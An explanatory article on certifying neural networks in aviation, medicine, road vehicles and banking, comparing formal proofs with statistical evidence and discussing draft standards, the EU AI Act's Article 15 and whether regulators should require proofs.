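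Suppose a network replaces a slow program that calculates an aircraft's braking distance from its speed. The program gives 600 metres at 60 metres per second and 620 metres at 61. Braking distance rises with speed, so the correct distance for any speed in between lies between 600 and 620 metres. If a verifier proves that the network's output stays between 595 and 630 metres over that range, the network's error there cannot exceed 30 metres. If 30 metres is too much, the engineers can split the range into smaller pieces and check each one, adding training data where the network really is inaccurate. Once the checked pieces cover every permitted speed, the error bound holds with certainty at all of them, not just with high probability.

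Clavière reports a proof for an avionics network. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban applies similar techniques to networks that estimate braking distance.

The method works because the slow program defines the right answer, and no such program exists for tissue slides. The method also needs a network with few inputs. If each input's range is divided into ten pieces, a network with five inputs has 100,000 regions to check, while one that reads a 784-pixel image has 10⁷⁸⁴.

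### A standard still in draft

The American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to do for learned models what DO-178C does for conventional software. If EASA and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, both accept it, manufacturers would not have to prepare two sets of evidence.

The first version of the standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in 2027.

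The draft mainly regulates the development process. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This means the model may make mistakes within agreed limits, which is closer to a statistical guarantee than a deductive one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the emphasis on the development process instead of the finished model. The concern is reasonable, because a team can document every step and still produce a bad model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties and show that the installed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and how fully the data cover the permitted inputs. Expected error has to be estimated statistically,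 but a verifier could prove a limit on sensitivity.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before writing general rules. It uses issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant agree on how a new kind of product can meet existing requirements.

One of the first cases concerned a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude in place of a slower algorithm. It falls under level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and the conditions for its use, details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out this means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof in the evidence, although a network of this kind might be small enough for one. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a Collins representative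 says the company verifies a function by its behaviour and effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

The FAA has also funded research on more structured safety arguments. Paul, Prince and colleagues show how a developer could state each premise of such an argument explicitly, using the example of an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. A reviewer can then challenge the premises one by one. Some might be theorems, but others, such as the claim that the training images represent real runways, need to be supported with data.

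### Has any approved product used a proof?

No approved product is publicly known to have a formal proof about its neural network or a conformal guarantee in its approval file. Regulators and companies keep most of these files confidential, so unpublished examples may exist.

In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA official's earlier estimate that a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. None of these reports confirms that an approval followed.

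### Tools that nobody has to trust

A developer who submits a program's output as evidence needs a reason to rely on that program. In aviation, establishing that the program is reliable is called tool qualification. In its September 2026 paper, EASA wrote of AI-based tools: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If nobody checks the output and safety depends on it, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C follows the same principle for conventional tools.

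This policy makes checkable proofs more attractive. A network verifier that outputs only "proved" would probably need qualification, which might be difficult because SoundnessBench exposed errors in three well-known verifiers. If the verifier also produces a checkable record of its reasoning, only the checker needs qualification. The same applies to an AI system that writes proofs in Lean.

But the word "fully" matters, because if the AI also translated the requirement into formal language, a person would have to review the translation or the developer would have to qualify the translator.

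Standards for other industries are starting to cover the same question. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) lists a draft standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also protect the system against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

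The article sets no minimum accuracy and names no method. A hospital's supplier could offer either certified accuracy or the results of simulated attacks as evidence of robustness. The requirements apply to aircraft through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own rules.

Article 15 is not yet binding. It was originally due to apply to standalone high-risk systems in August 2026, but Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that in June the European Parliament approved a delay to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU law, the date is 2 August 2028. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) notes that some new rules started to apply on 2 December 2026. According to Matheson, the rules with that deadline cover labels on AI-generated content and ban systems that create sexual images of children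 or intimate images without consent.

Harmonised standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice. A provider that follows one gets a legal presumption that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting these standards, including prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains "how to select, apply and manage formal methods" to prove that neural networks are robust. Its use is voluntary, and because it describes a methodology, the developer and the regulator still have to agree on which properties matter and how large a change in its input the network must tolerate.

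### Medicine

The FDA relies mainly on measured results. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the software detected about 87% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. The FDA accepted these error rates because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The study is evidence for the rate claim from the first section, and a proof about the network could not have replaced it.

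Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, is closer to the tissue classifier. It marks suspicious areas on images of prostate biopsies. Sixteen pathologists examined 527 slide images with and without the software, which improved their detection of cancer by 7.3% on average. The study measured how well pathologists and software worked together. A proof of local robustness would not cover this, since a pathologist can overlook a correct warning or accept a wrong one.

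In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies report confidence intervals, give results for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor performance after release.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer agree with it in advance on future changes to a model. The manufacturer describes which parts of the model it may modify and how it will test each new version. It can then release versions that pass those tests without submitting a new application. This suits statistical evidence, because the manufacturer can repeat the same tests. A manufacturer that relied on a proof would have to verify the network again after each retraining, and a better model might be harder to verify.

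### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, gives guidance on setting safety requirements, managing data, testing, and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The resulting evidence is mostly about the development process, though the argument can include statistics and proofs.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act holds self-driving cars to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver but harder to measure, because crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from drunk or distracted ones.

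EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles suggest that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death in ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's driverless total. Approval therefore also depends on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, simulations, and tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must report on safety once the vehicles are in service.

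American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle safety standards. The federal regulator does not approve cars before sale, but it can investigate crashes and order recalls. It therefore often acts on evidence from public roads.

### Banking

The Bank of England's model-risk rules have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. These banks must keep a list of their models, rank them by risk and have independent staff validate them. American guidance from 2011 introduced the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with the knowledge and authority to change a model. The guidance also called for comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

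A proof could contribute to a review of a model. For example, a bank could prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. The reviewers would still need repayment records to find out whether the scores predict defaults.

American law also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A proof that the model is monotone would not satisfy this requirement, but an additive model can support both such a proof and the specific reasons.

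### Should the law require proof?

The main argument for requiring formal proofs is that regulators can check them. A regulator that receives a checkable proof doesn't need to trust the vendor's choice of test cases. If there is a counterexample, the regulator can run the network on it and see the violation. By contrast, experts can disagree about whether the same test results show "appropriate" accuracy. If the vendor wants to keep its weights secret, a zero-knowledge proof can sometimes establish the property without revealing them.

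Proofs cover worst cases, including the rare inputs that random tests miss and attackers look for. Requiring proofs would also force developers to write down what their systems must never do, and developers can find mistakes while searching for a proof, before anyone gets hurt.

Formal verifiers have proved properties of large neural networks, including one with 138 million parameters, but most of these proofs cover only tiny changes to individual images. Opponents' objection that verification cannot handle large models therefore still holds for broader properties. Levy and Perl argue that verification cannot handle networks with more than a few thousand neurons, which is too low a limit, and propose statistical certification instead.

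A general requirement would therefore favour small models, which may be less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, the best ordinary classifiers are wrong less than 1% of the time. The network with the highest certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 is wrong on 16.5% of unaltered photographs and at most 34% of altered ones. Even if every attack on an ordinary classifier succeeded, that classifier would make fewer mistakes overall unless attackers altered at least about 19% of the photographs. Few hospitals face attacks on that share of their slides, so a rule requiring this kind of robustness could harm more patients than it protected.

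If a requirement for proof is vague, vendors could meet it with an unimportant theorem, such as one about camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, and truthfully advertise a "provable" model.

These objections are stronger against requiring proof for every model than against requiring it for specific properties. A regulator could require a proof where the system has few inputs, experts can define the right behaviour, and failures would be serious. The braking monitor described earlier meets these conditions, as do some networks that replace a known calculation. For the tissue classifier, a regulator would do more for patients by requiring a larger test on independent slides, with separate results for rare tumours.

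The regulator, not the vendor, should also approve the specification. For the braking monitor, the regulator would decide how much braking force on a wet road may be assumed in the proof, and who has to measure it.
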